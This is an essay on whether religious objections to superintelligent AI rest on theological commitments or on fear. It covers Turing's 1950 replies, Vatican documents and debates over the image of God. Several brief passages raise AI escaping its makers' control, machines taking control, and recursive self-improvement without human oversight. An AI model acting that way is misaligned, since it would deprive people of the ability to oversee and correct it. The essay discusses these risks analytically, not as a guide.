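# Theological objections to superintelligent AI, and whether they rest on commitments or fears

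## What is objected to, and three kinds of objection

Theological objections to superintelligent AI are arguments, based at least partly on religious belief, that machines far more intelligent than people cannot exist, should not exist, or would harm us. Religious thinkers have made them in philosophical essays, church documents and sermons. Most of these thinkers are Christian, though Jewish, Muslim and Asian writers have also considered the question.

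Critics have long suspected that something other than argument drives the objections. The objectors may only be restating what they believed about God and humanity before anyone built a computer, or they may fear superintelligence and find theological reasons afterwards. Either suspicion might be right about one objection and wrong about another, so it helps to separate the objections before asking where they come from.

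### Superintelligence, and where AI stands

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its usual meaning. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Among these fields Bostrom lists social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. The definition allows any material, so a superintelligence could be a digital computer or a piece of cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects. They can do things that no individual can, but they are very bad at some things that any individual does easily, such as holding a conversation in real time.

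Bostrom also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. His definition concerns what a system can do, so one with no inner life could meet it. That matters here because so much of the theology is about inner life. In this report, superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any intellectual task a human can, but some writers use the term for machines that go well beyond us.

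At the end of 2026 superintelligence does not yet exist, but the companies that build AI now discuss it as a practical problem. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery, and that someone must limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The next day, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century the most famous open problem about prime numbers, had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. He also reported that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment (roughly, how reliably the model pursues the goals its makers intend).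 According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. So machines have passed the best humans in some fields, but not in practically every field, which is what Bostrom's definition requires.

### Two Vatican documents

Two Catholic texts come up often in this debate. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence from two dicasteries (departments of the Church's central administration), one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. *Magnifica Humanitas* carries more authority because it is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches in his own name. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo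 XIV* (2026) gives 15 May 2026 as the date Leo signed it, ten days before its release.

### It cannot exist, it must not be built, it will harm us

William Dembski, an American mathematician and philosopher best known for defending intelligent design, holds that superintelligence cannot exist. In his January 2024 essay *Artificial General Intelligence as an Idol for Destruction*, he defines AGI as a machine that matches and then exceeds all human cognitive ability, a definition that includes superintelligence. He argues that AGI will "now and ever remain in the realm of science fiction" because the human mind is not a mechanical device.

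Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, holds that nobody should build superintelligent AI. He signed the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Moore's view that creating such machines is unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

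*Antiqua et Nova* gives an example of the objection that AI will harm us. The Vatican regards work as part of the meaning of life on earth and a path to growth, and says that a programme of replacing more and more human work with technology "would be detrimental to humanity". Presumably this would be true even if everyone still got paid.

The three kinds of objection call for different replies. "It cannot exist" is a claim about what is possible, and a working machine would refute it. "It will harm us" combines a forecast with a judgement about what counts as harm, and one can dispute either. "It must not be built" is a moral claim, but it often depends on a forecast of harm. Moore objects to machines "that nobody knows how to control", and he also asks for the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases. If somebody learned to control superintelligence, most of his stated reason would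 no longer apply. The Statement as a whole is conditional in the same way, and one of its signatories, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Safety research does not answer someone who thinks that making a superior mind usurps a role belonging to God. For that person, making a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be as much a usurpation as making a murderous one, and possibly a more tempting one. The religious signatories of the Statement, who also include Paolo Benanti, who has advised the papacy on AI, may well hold a similar view in private. But the text they signed does not depend on that view, which is presumably why Steve Bannon and Prince Harry could sign it too.

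### Impossible and dangerous at once

Some of these writers appear to warn against superintelligence while also holding that it is impossible, which invites the complaint that they are worrying about something that cannot happen. Dembski does both in one essay, and he has not changed his mind. Mind Matters (2025), an online magazine, reports his opinions that AGI is a myth and that people are making an idol of it. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* looks open to the same complaint. It denies that AI can think, and later asks for serious attention to the worry that AI might threaten the survival of humanity.

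In the Vatican's case there is a good answer, which depends on distinguishing performance claims from nature claims. People easily confuse the two. A performance claim is about what a machine can do, such as prove a new theorem or persuade a stranger to hand over their savings, and tests can check it. A nature claim is about what a machine is, such as whether it understands the theorem it has just proved, and even a perfect score on every test might not settle it.

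The Vatican's denial is mostly a claim about AI's nature. According to *Antiqua et Nova*, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". A footnote extends this to a future AGI, which "would still remain functional in nature" even if it appeared truly intelligent. In this view, human intelligence belongs to a whole person, with a body, a history and an orientation towards truth and goodness, whereas engineers call a system intelligent when it produces the right responses, however it produces them. The Vatican makes no general prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, and calls their future capabilities "unpredictable".

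A denial about AI's nature is compatible with accepting that AI is dangerous, because danger depends on performance. A system can escape its makers' control without understanding anything. The two dicasteries note that human control may diminish as systems become better at learning independently. They also discuss some AI researchers' fear that autonomous weapons could lead to machines capable of destruction on a huge scale, though in the near term they worry more about malicious people than runaway machines. So the Vatican can grant that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense may arrive and still deny that it would be intelligent in the sense that matters to theology. Strictly, then, it objects to the word "intelligence" and does not claim that superintelligence cannot exist.

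In the case of idolatry, which means giving a created thing the worship or ultimate trust owed to God, the claim about AI's nature is part of the argument that AI is dangerous. An idol deceives because it is less than it seems. The dicasteries think AI could prove more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths and could not speak, because AI does speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". Their warning depends on AI performing well while lacking the nature its performance suggests.

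*Antiqua et Nova* is not always clear about whether its claims concern performance. It says AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", and "currently" makes this sound like a performance claim that next year's model might overturn. Elsewhere it says, without that qualifier, that human thought "eludes programming" and that nobody can get "wisdom of the heart" from a machine. Bostrom's list includes general wisdom and social skills. A panel of judges could test a machine for wisdom if wisdom means giving advice that turns out well, but not if it means loving what is true and good. The Vatican probably means something nearer to love, but a reader could take several of these sentences either way, and they are the ones most likely to cause embarrassment later.

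Objectors who retreat to nature claims can't be refuted by any benchmark, but for the same reason their claims can't help us predict what the machine will do next. A believer who was worried about jobs or weapons would therefore be wrong to feel reassured on hearing that AI does not really think.

None of this helps Dembski, because he also denies that AI can match human performance. He writes that artificial intelligence "can never bootstrap itself to full human functioning", then adds in a parenthesis that it will not have consciousness or emotions either. The argument that Mind Matters reports is also about performance: Tesla's driving software learns from billions of video frames, while people learn to drive from far less, so human intelligence is different in kind and probably beyond any machine's reach. Such a claim can be tested and may prove false. In 2024 he could point out that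 the advances so far had been "domain specific", citing text generation, driving and game playing. That is harder to say once the list includes the Riemann hypothesis, although AI could succeed in many fields without succeeding in all of them.

Dembski avoids the contradiction differently, by locating the danger in people's belief in AGI rather than in the machine. On his account, an idol's power comes from what its worshippers think it is, so AGI can do damage through "the faith that it is attainable". People who expect machines to equal them start to regard themselves as machines and treat each other accordingly. This position is consistent because believing in something impossible can still harm people, as it has harmed those who lost their savings to men claiming to have a perpetual motion machine. Dembski compares AGI to the Tower of Babel, which could not reach heaven but still brought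 trouble on its builders.

But Dembski's warning differs from Moore's, and the two are not really allies. If Dembski is right, there will be no uncontrollable superintelligence to prohibit, and he says Elon Musk's fear of AGI running amok is somewhat less urgent because AGI does not appear imminent. His objection also depends on the impossibility claim in a way that the Vatican's does not. He asks whether a machine that clearly exceeded every human capability would still be an idol or just a fact to live with, but he sets the question aside as a counterfactual without evidence.

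There would be a real contradiction only if an author held that no machine could ever outperform us and also feared being outperformed. Neither Dembski nor the Vatican does both. The combination may be more common in conversation than in print.

### Commitments and fears

A prior commitment is a belief that someone holds before considering the evidence about AI and that shapes how they read it. Religious authors are often open about theirs. *Antiqua et Nova* starts from "an integral vision of the human person" and the verse in Genesis about God creating human beings in his own image, and only later analyzes AI. Dembski's case is less clear. He insists that his is "not a religious essay" but a philosophical and scientific critique for which religious themes provide a lens. Yet he also writes that AGI cannot be God's equal and will "thus also never rival the creatures made in God's image",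 a conclusion that rests partly on a theological premise. People who aren't religious can have prior commitments too. The view that the mind is a kind of computer, which Dembski attributes to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is one that favors the possibility of AGI.

Fear is the expectation of something bad together with the wish that it should not happen. It can be the subject of an argument, as when an author describes a danger and gives grounds for expecting it. It can also motivate a conclusion, as when a person concludes that machines cannot think because it would be dreadful if they could. Alan Turing, the British mathematician, accused his opponents of this second kind of reasoning in 1950. Showing that a particular author reasons this way requires more evidence than the fact that the author is worried.

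So an objection can rest on both a commitment and a fear. Commitments can produce fears. Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026) quotes Leo's belief that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". Someone who believes this has a reason to dread a technology expected to abolish illness, old age and dependence. A transhumanist, who thinks we should use technology to overcome the limits of the human condition, would welcome the same technology, though the two may agree on every fact about the machines. A commitment can also calm a fear, since anyone as sure as Dembski that AGI is unattainable need not worry about a robot uprising.

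A fear can also be well founded, by which I mean only that evidence open to anyone, of any religion or none, supports it. The builders of these systems now voice several of the same fears as the clergy. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal under which AI companies would agree on limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, says that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems producing ever more capable successors with nobody checking. His reason is secular, since it rests on uncertainty about alignment. The builders have a stake in the matter, and Landymore found it comic that Altman should be alarmed by the speed of something he is in charge of. Still,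 their agreement with Moore shows that his fear of losing control does not depend on his being an evangelical.

The object of the fear also matters. Some people fear that a machine will escape control, and evidence can bear on how likely that is. Others fear that a machine might show human reason to be nothing special, but disliking a truth is no evidence against it. Fear therefore does the most harm in the objection that superintelligence cannot exist, where it is irrelevant. In the objection that superintelligence will harm us, the right response to the fear is to examine it by asking how likely the harm is.

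## Turing's theological objection and his charge of wishful thinking

The suspicion that religious objections to thinking machines are really fears is nearly as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) set aside the question of whether machines can think, which he considered "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and asked instead whether a machine could pass for a human being in a typed conversation. He called this test the imitation game, though it is now known as the Turing test. He then answered nine objections, beginning with a theological argument that machines cannot think. The second, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was the hope that machines cannot think because it would be dreadful if they could. He suggested that this hope accounted for much of the theological argument's popularity.

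Turing doesn't say whose theological argument he is answering, but he had real opponents. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that a machine might eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect. Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk of Downside Abbey, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from the research. The same month, Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Turing's university, complained in a lecture that mechanical ideas of thought weakened religious beliefs on which good conduct had depended.

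### The argument from the soul

Turing states the objection in three sentences, which come apart into three premises and a conclusion:

1. Thinking is something the immortal soul does, so nothing without such a soul can think.
2. God has given an immortal soul to every man and woman.
3. God has not given one to any other animal, or to any machine.
4. So no animal or machine can think.

If God has given no machine a soul, it follows only that no machine thinks now, because God might give one a soul later. To conclude that no machine can think, the objector has to add that God never will give one a soul, or that even God could not.

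It is also unclear whether the objection is about what machines are or what they can do. If a soul is necessary for thinking but not for behaving as if one thought, a soulless machine could win the imitation game, and could even be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. If nothing without a soul could behave that intelligently, the objection is a prediction, and if a machine did behave that way, the objector would have to grant it a soul or give up the prediction. Turing evidently had the first version in mind, which no test could disprove, because he remarks that people who hold this objection "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

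### Women, elephants and the sun

Turing says he cannot accept any part of the argument but will try to answer it "in theological terms". This is a legitimate approach, because you can show that someone's beliefs don't support their conclusion without sharing those beliefs.

Turing first says that he would find the argument more convincing if it grouped animals with humans, because he sees a bigger difference between living and lifeless things than between people and other animals. This is an odd complaint, since the revised argument would still separate machines from humans. He uses it to suggest that the orthodox dividing line is arbitrary, and he thinks Christians would see this if they considered how it looks to someone of another religion. As an illustration, he asks how Christians regard "the Moslem view that women have no souls".

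Muslims do not hold that women have no souls. The Qur'an promises Paradise to those who have faith and do good, "whether male or female" (4:124), and Brandeis University's *Muslim Sexual Ethics* cites the verse as making clear that men and women are spiritually equal. Cahill (2019), in *Intelligent Souls?*, traces the story largely to England in the 1690s. English polemicists had been using ideas about the soul to attack their religious and political opponents, and they applied the same ideas to Islam. Mary Wollstonecraft treated the story as fact in *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*, and it has persisted in the West since. People have also claimed that Christian bishops decreed in 585 that women have no souls. According to First Things' *The Myth of Soulless Women*, that legend began a thousand years later with a pamphlet that a young scholar wrote as a joke.

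The mistake invalidates Turing's example but not his argument, which needs only some religion with a different view of which beings have souls. The transmigration of souls, which he mentions a few paragraphs later, would have been a better example. People who believe a soul can pass from a human into an animal will find it strange to hear that animals have no souls.

Even with a good example, though, Turing shows only that the third premise is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept the tradition it comes from. He doesn't show that it is false, because if God really had given immortal souls to only one species, that would look arbitrary to outsiders too.

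Turing's next reply, which is much better, is that the argument implies "a serious restriction of the omnipotence of the Almighty". Believers admit that God cannot make one equal to two, but surely he is free to give an elephant a soul if he sees fit. We might expect him to do so only along with a mutation that gave the elephant a brain good enough for the soul to use. Turing then makes the same argument about machines. He says we may find it harder to accept, but only because we think God is less likely to consider the circumstances suitable.

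This rules out the word "can" in the conclusion, because anyone who believes in an omnipotent God who gives souls as he chooses has to admit that he could give one to a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* agrees. It restates the objection as the belief that a separate, non-material thing does our thinking (substance dualism), combined with the belief that God alone decides which bodies get one. Even if we grant both, it finds no reason why God could not unite souls with digital computers, "or rocks, for that matter".

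Turing's appeal to God's omnipotence shows only that a thinking machine is possible, not that any exists. God could also give a soul to a rock, but nobody concludes from this that any rock thinks. A careful objector can therefore accept Turing's reply and still claim that no machine thinks, because God has not in fact given a soul to one.

Turing seems to think that God gives souls to creatures equipped to use them, as in his example of an elephant that receives a soul along with a better brain. If engineers build a good enough machine, then, we may expect God to give it a soul. Turing says that the rest of his paper discusses the circumstances in which this might happen, which turns a theological problem into an engineering one. But this relies on an assumption about God's policy, since a God who is free to give a soul to a well-equipped machine is also free to withhold it. According to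 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no especially good reason why God would choose certain computers, and no particularly good reason to rule it out. On these premises, nobody knows whether a given machine thinks, so neither Turing nor the objector has established his conclusion.

An objector might also reject Turing's elephant example from the start. Turing grants that God cannot do what is contradictory, such as making one equal to two, so one could argue that a thinking computer is also a contradiction. If a soul is by definition the principle of life in a living body, perhaps a computer could not have one and still be a computer. That would be a serious argument, but a different one, because it would depend on the nature of thought or of machines and not on what God has or hasn't chosen to do.

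Turing also considers whether building such machines would usurp God's power of creating souls, and thinks it would do so no more than having children does. In both cases we would be instruments of God's will, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". The comparison suits believers who hold that parents supply the body and God the soul. It shows that supplying a body for a soul is not irreverent in itself, though someone could still think that God has approved of doing so by having children but not by building machines.

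Turing then dismisses the theology as "mere speculation" and says he is not very impressed with theological arguments, whatever they support. He gives the example of Galileo's opponents, who quoted a verse in Joshua about the sun standing still and a psalm about the earth's fixed foundations as refutations of Copernicus. He says the argument seems futile now but made "a quite different impression" before people had our present knowledge.

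The Galileo case alone is weak support for a general rule, though more examples would be easy to find. The bigger problem is that the comparison fits only one version of the objection, the prediction that no soulless machine will ever converse like a person. Observation can settle that prediction, just as it let astronomers settle whether the earth moves. An objector who makes it should therefore worry about being proved wrong, as Galileo's opponents were. But if the objector claims only that the machine has no soul, however well it talks, it is hard to say what observation could settle the question.

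### Bringsjord's defence

Most philosophers have treated the theological objection as the feeblest on Turing's list. Selmer Bringsjord, a cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is an exception. In *God, souls, and Turing* (2010), he says the received view is that the objection is "as weak as can be". He defends the objection, says it is not the "pushover" Turing and others have taken it to be, and concludes that Turing's response fails. Nobody seems to have published an answer to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of the objection takes the opposite view to Bringsjord's and doesn't mention him.

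The two verdicts are largely compatible. Bringsjord is right that Turing's response fails if it was meant to show that the objector's premises are false, or that any machine thinks. The encyclopedia is also right that an objector cannot rule out thinking machines if God can give souls to whatever he likes. The soul argument, as Turing wrote it, seems to survive a poor reply but still fail to establish its conclusion.

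Some Christians think the theological objection should not be defended. Russell Bjork, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Soul*, calls the supposed conflict between human-level AI and biblical teaching on the soul "ill-founded". He concludes that Christian theology does not require a limit on what AI engineers can achieve. The British brain scientist Donald MacKay, in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*, rejects the idea of a soul that interacts with the brain from outside, and explores the idea that brain activity embodies conscious experience. He thinks it is a mistake to say that either brains or computers think, presumably because it is people who think. Yet he considers it an open question, "even in light of the Christian doctrine of man", whether some kinds of mechanism could embody a conscious agent. A Christian can therefore reject the objection's first premise. The objection follows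 from one account of the soul, together with a view about which beings God has given souls so far, rather than from Christian belief as such.

### "Let us hope and believe"

Turing words the "heads in the sand" objection so that its fault is obvious: "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so let us hope and believe that they cannot think. He says people seldom put it so openly, but it affects most of us who think about the matter. We like to believe that we are superior to the rest of creation, and would prefer to be shown to be *necessarily* superior, because then we could not lose our "commanding position". He expects the feeling to be especially strong in intellectual people, who value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base human superiority on it. He doesn't think the objection is substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation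 would be more appropriate", he writes, and suggests seeking it in the transmigration of souls. He is presumably joking that people who may be reborn as something else have less reason to mind who is in command.

Turing's dismissal is hard to fault logically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates three fears that the objection combines: that we would lose our best reason for thinking ourselves superior, that machines might replace us, and that they might enslave or exterminate us. It points out that someone who took these fears seriously and believed thinking machines were possible might well have reasons to stop trying to build them.

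Turing also took the fears seriously. In a BBC talk in May 1951 he said that if machines came to think better than we do, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", and that the danger could certainly give us anxiety. In another talk written about the same time, he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He and the people he described as having their heads in the sand agreed about what might be coming, but he objected to their treating dread as a reason to think it would not come.

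Turing's most important remark for later arguments about religion and AI is that the popularity of the theological argument is "clearly connected with this feeling", meaning the wish to believe that humans are superior. He offers no evidence for the connection, quotes no believer, and doesn't consider other explanations, such as that people accept the argument because their churches taught them its premises. Those premises are much older than computers, so nobody came to believe in the soul in order to feel superior to computers, though the wish to be superior to animals might have played some part. Turing's claim is a conjecture about psychology. It may be right, and a survey could test his prediction that the feeling is strong in intellectual people.

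Turing had already put the religious objection down to emotion in a 1948 report. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* notes that this report and a 1947 talk were forerunners of the 1950 paper, and that both remained unpublished in his lifetime. In the report he lists an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power, and a religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He calls both objections "purely emotional" and says they do not really need refuting, though he thinks that producing the machines would probably have some effect. The religious objection in 1948 was that nobody should build the machines, but by 1950 it had become an argument that they could not think, and Turing answered its premises before returning to the emotion.

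Turing was right to answer the premises of the soul argument, because his charge of wishful thinking could not have refuted them by itself. Even if everyone who ever accepted the argument did so out of wounded pride, that would not settle whether thinking requires an immortal soul or whether God has given one to a machine. Rejecting the premises because of the pride would be the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a claim only because of where the belief in it came from.

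Turing's own motives could be questioned in the same way. According to the *Scrapbook*, he "happily called himself 'a heretic'" for contradicting common assumptions about human uniqueness. His friend Robin Gandy, a fellow logician, said that Turing intended the 1950 paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda", to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently. He too had a conclusion he wanted people to reach, but that is no reason to dismiss his point about the elephant.

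## The image of God, and what a thinking machine would put at risk

Turing suspected that people deny that machines can think because they like to feel superior to the rest of creation. Jews and Christians also have a scriptural reason to think human beings are special. In Genesis 1:26–27, God makes humans, and no other creature, in his own image and likeness, and believers have long used this passage to explain why human life has worth. A machine that had whatever makes us images of God would therefore seem to threaten that explanation as well as our pride.

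How serious the threat is depends on what the image of God consists of, which neither Genesis nor the creeds explain. The theologian Christopher Kaiser notes that the creeds say God created us in his image, body and rational soul, but do not define human nature precisely enough to support direct conclusions about AI.

In *Creating in Our Own Image* (2002), Noreen Herzfeld sorts most theologians' accounts of the image of God into three groups. On the substantive reading, the image is something in our nature, usually reason. On the functional reading, it is the task of ruling and caring for the earth on God's behalf. On the relational reading, it lies in our relationships with God and with each other.

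We can apply all three to an imaginary machine that reasons better than any human in every subject. Governments have gradually handed it the management of farming, energy and the climate, and the planet is in better shape than it has been for centuries. It is also good company, and people who talk to it every evening sincerely call it a friend.

### Reason, rule and relationship

Thomas Aquinas located the image of God in the human intellect, and Augustine in reason, memory and will together. According to Herzfeld, most Christian writers up to the Reformation connected it with the intellect in some way, partly because Greek philosophy had taught them that reason was the most godlike human faculty and what separates us from other animals.

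Herzfeld points out that the substantive reading treats reason as a quality that exists apart from any action that demonstrates it. A machine that produces better proofs and plans than we do would therefore threaten this reading only if it also possessed reason. To say that it does is to make a claim about its nature. Some Catholic philosophers argue that no machine could possess an intellect because the intellect is immaterial. On Augustine's version, the machine would also need a will of its own, and a good record in managing farmland doesn't show that it has one.

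A thinking machine would put the functional reading at greater risk. In 1915 Johannes Hehn argued that "image of God" was a royal title rather than a description of human nature. The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad developed the idea by comparing human beings to the statues that ancient kings put up in provinces where they did not appear in person, to show who ruled there. He thought God had placed human beings on earth in the same way, as his "sovereign emblem". Herzfeld mentions later evidence for von Rad's view, a statue of a local ruler found at Tell Fekheyre in Syria in 1979. Its inscription refers to the statue by Aramaic forms of both the words that Genesis uses, "image" and "likeness".

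If being the image of God means doing the job of ruling the world, then robots that did it better than we do might be better images of God. Marius Dorobantu (2022) raises this possibility in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks we have set a low standard, given factory farming and the heating of the atmosphere. He also expects that robots wouldn't need to rebel, because we will probably hand over power ourselves if they are competent and convenient enough.

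Von Rad's comparison to a king's statue suggests that competence isn't enough to make a machine the image of God. The statue represents the king because he had it put there, and a finer one that somebody else set up next to it would not represent him. If the image is an appointment, God would have to appoint the machine. Without that appointment, we would still hold the office while the machine did the work, like a monarch who reigns while the ministers govern, and some believers would call that a dereliction of duty. *Can Robots go to Heaven?* (Matalon, 2021) quotes a 2019 statement of principles from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission, which denies that any technology should ever "usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God has entrusted to human beings alone. So the functional reading doesn't imply that such a machine is impossible, but it does give people a reason not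 to put it in charge.

Dorobantu answers that ruling the world was never the whole human task. He follows the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who thought that human beings have a priestly vocation to raise the material world towards God. A machine might take over the administration and leave the priesthood to us. Stăniloae taught this before Dorobantu applied it to AI, so it wasn't invented for that purpose. But it makes the distinctively human task one that nobody can inspect. It also borrows from the relational reading, because it excludes the machine on the grounds that the priestly task belongs to a relationship of love between God and human beings.

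Karl Barth, the Swiss Protestant theologian, gave the relational reading its most influential form. He held that the image "does not consist in anything that man is or does". God says "Let *us* make humankind", which Barth took to show that the Trinity already contains an "I" and a "Thou". The next verse says that God created human beings "male and female". So Barth identified the image with relationship itself, first with God and then with each other, rather than with our capacity for it.

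Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes on theology, prefers Barth's approach. She thinks our fear of being replaced comes from the functional reading, and that "if our center is in our relationships, then we need not fear replacement". She has a 93-year-old friend who can now do very little but is still, in her view, an intelligent human being in the image of God.

But the imaginary machine has friends too. To judge whether such a friendship could be real, Herzfeld borrows Barth's four conditions for a full encounter between two people:

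1. They look each other in the eye, which means that each recognises the other as a distinct fellow being and is open to being known.
2. They speak to and hear each other, with real understanding on both sides.
3. They help each other.
4. They do so gladly, without coercion.

The machine does best at speaking and hearing. Herzfeld calls passing the Turing test a prerequisite for this, though the machine must also understand the words. Mutual help is harder. Barth says that he needs the assistance of others "as a fish needs water", and it isn't clear what a machine that outreasons everyone and governs the world would need from the people it talks to. A less capable machine might therefore make a better friend. Herzfeld concludes that a true artificial "other" would need self-consciousness and free will, and she returns to the question in a later book, *The Artifice of Intelligence*.

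Dorobantu emphasizes vulnerability. He argues that we form deep relationships because we are mortal, need one another and can get hurt, and Christians believe that God himself accepted suffering and death in Christ. He thinks a machine with backup copies on several computers would risk nothing, and he expects AI to be too coldly rational to do anything as reckless as falling in love.

This argument depends on guesses about engineering. A machine that needs electricity, and that its owners can switch off or retrain, is not obviously invulnerable. "Cold calculation" is a fair description of a chess program, but it fits less well for systems that have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, some of it emotional. Dorobantu is more cautious about whether a machine could be a self, and says it would be unwise to rule this out until we understand what makes a self.

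None of this affects the relationship that Barth puts first. A machine could threaten that relationship only if God addressed it and it could answer him. Nobody knows how to test for this, and if God chose to address a machine, a believer would seem to have no grounds for complaint.

### If human worth rests on property X

Matalon, in what was a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, gives the threat a general form. Spelled out, the argument runs:

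1. Human beings are worth more than anything else on earth because they alone have some property X.
2. A machine comes to have X.
3. So human beings are not alone in having X, and the reason for thinking them worth more has gone.

The argument is valid, and some believers do hold something like its first premise. The Walter Bradley Center's *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* defends "human exceptionalism", the view that humans have a unique status in the created order, and says that human intellect is superior to that of other living things in kind as well as degree. It objects that people increasingly cite AI's performance as a reason to doubt this. Anyone who puts the claim like that makes it depend on what engineers do next. Theo-Puzzles' *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (2022) lists things machines can now do that once looked like signs of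 a rationality only humans had, such as recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess.

However, the argument refutes only the claim that human beings alone have reason. If reason gives them their worth, they keep that worth when a machine also acquires reason, just as a child is worth no less after a sister is born. The machine would change their rank, but this would lower their worth only if worth depended on rank, and very few theologians would say that it does when asked directly.

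Christians in particular have little reason to say that a machine that reasons better than we do would demean us, because they have traditionally believed in created minds far better than ours. Aquinas thought that angels have more perfect intellects than human beings and, in that respect, bear God's image more perfectly too, but he did not conclude that human beings were worthless. If the existence of angels doesn't demean us, being outreasoned can't do so by itself. People may object more to a machine because we made it, or because it might take their jobs, but those are different objections.

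Some objectors seem to think of worth as rank. After Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a lifelike talking robot, in October 2017, Reasons to Believe's *Does Development of Artificial Intelligence Undermine Human Exceptionalism?* (2018) called this a dangerous precedent, because raising machines to the status of human beings "threatens to undermine human dignity and worth". This is a reasonable worry if it means that a government will take rights less seriously once it hands them out as publicity. But it needs an argument if it means that human beings are worth less whenever something else is worth as much.

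If a theologian ties human worth to an ability demanding enough to exclude a clever computer, that ability will also exclude some people. Newborn babies can't reason, and people with advanced dementia may be unable to hold a conversation or look after anything. The theologian must then either deny that these people have that worth or explain how they have it without the ability.

### Darwin got there first

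According to Dorobantu, theologians had mostly stopped identifying the image of God with reason before computers started to reason. Evolutionary science showed that humans belong to the same family tree as other animals and share most of their DNA with their nearest relatives. Researchers also found that other species have, in whole or in part, most of the mental capacities once thought uniquely human. Dorobantu says the substantive reading now has few adherents, and that theologians replaced it with functional and relational readings, which do not need a uniquely human faculty. He thinks theology gained from this, and quotes the Victorian theologian Aubrey Moore's remark that Darwinism came "under the guise of a foe" and "did the work of a friend".

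The dates support him on the main point. Hehn published in 1915, before there were computers to fear. But Herzfeld's history suggests that Darwin wasn't the only cause. Hehn and von Rad asked what a Hebrew word meant in the ancient Near East, and other critics disliked the substantive reading because it treats human nature as static and tends to split the mind from the body. She adds that the substantive reading still had strong evangelical defenders when she wrote. The Bradley Center's argument shows that it survives, and it may well be more common among ordinary churchgoers than among theology professors.

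Dorobantu also expects AI to help theologians. In *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* he argues that they are unlikely to settle what the image of God is on theological grounds alone, because too many of the interpretations are appealing. Comparing humans with animals doesn't narrow them down, since we differ from animals in so many ways, but comparing humans with AI might, because an AI could match our abilities and still be very unlike us.

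### Clarification or evasion?

Matalon, who is an atheist, observes that the readings of the image of God that give up on specific human properties are best equipped to survive superintelligence. If human beings are special because God chose them, or because they transcend rational explanation, then no feat of engineering could show otherwise. Matalon also sees the drawback that nobody can rebut the claim of transcendence "on rational grounds" either. A critic will say that theologians switched to a claim we can't check once the evidence began to go against the one we could.

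Dorobantu gives this critic some evidence in *Cognitive Vulnerability, Artificial Intelligence, and the Image of God in Humans*, where he writes that human distinctiveness is part of divine revelation and so "non-negotiable in its core claim". Even if AI came to emulate human behaviour completely, "we would still be distinctive somehow", and theologians would have to work out how. This is plainly a prior commitment, because he holds the conclusion before he has found the reason for it.

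Someone can keep a conclusion while changing the reasons for it without being evasive. Most of us are surer that cruelty is wrong than we are of any theory of why, and we don't drop the belief when a theory fails. But we should ask whether the new reasons have any support apart from their usefulness in defending the conclusion. The functional reading does, because it rests on what we know about royal statues. Barth's reading also has independent support, but less securely. He took it from the wording of Genesis and the life of Jesus, and had no computers in mind, but another theologian, Wolfhart Pannenberg, accused him of projecting a modern philosophy of "I" and "Thou" onto God.

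Dorobantu's emphasis on vulnerability is more doubtful, although the idea that God reveals himself in weakness is as old as Saint Paul. Choosing vulnerability as what makes us distinctive, partly because machines seem to lack it, raises the same problem again when somebody builds a vulnerable machine. In *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) cite Dorobantu's own warning about "another kind of 'theology of the gaps'", in which theologians locate the image of God in whatever AI cannot yet do and have to move it every few years.

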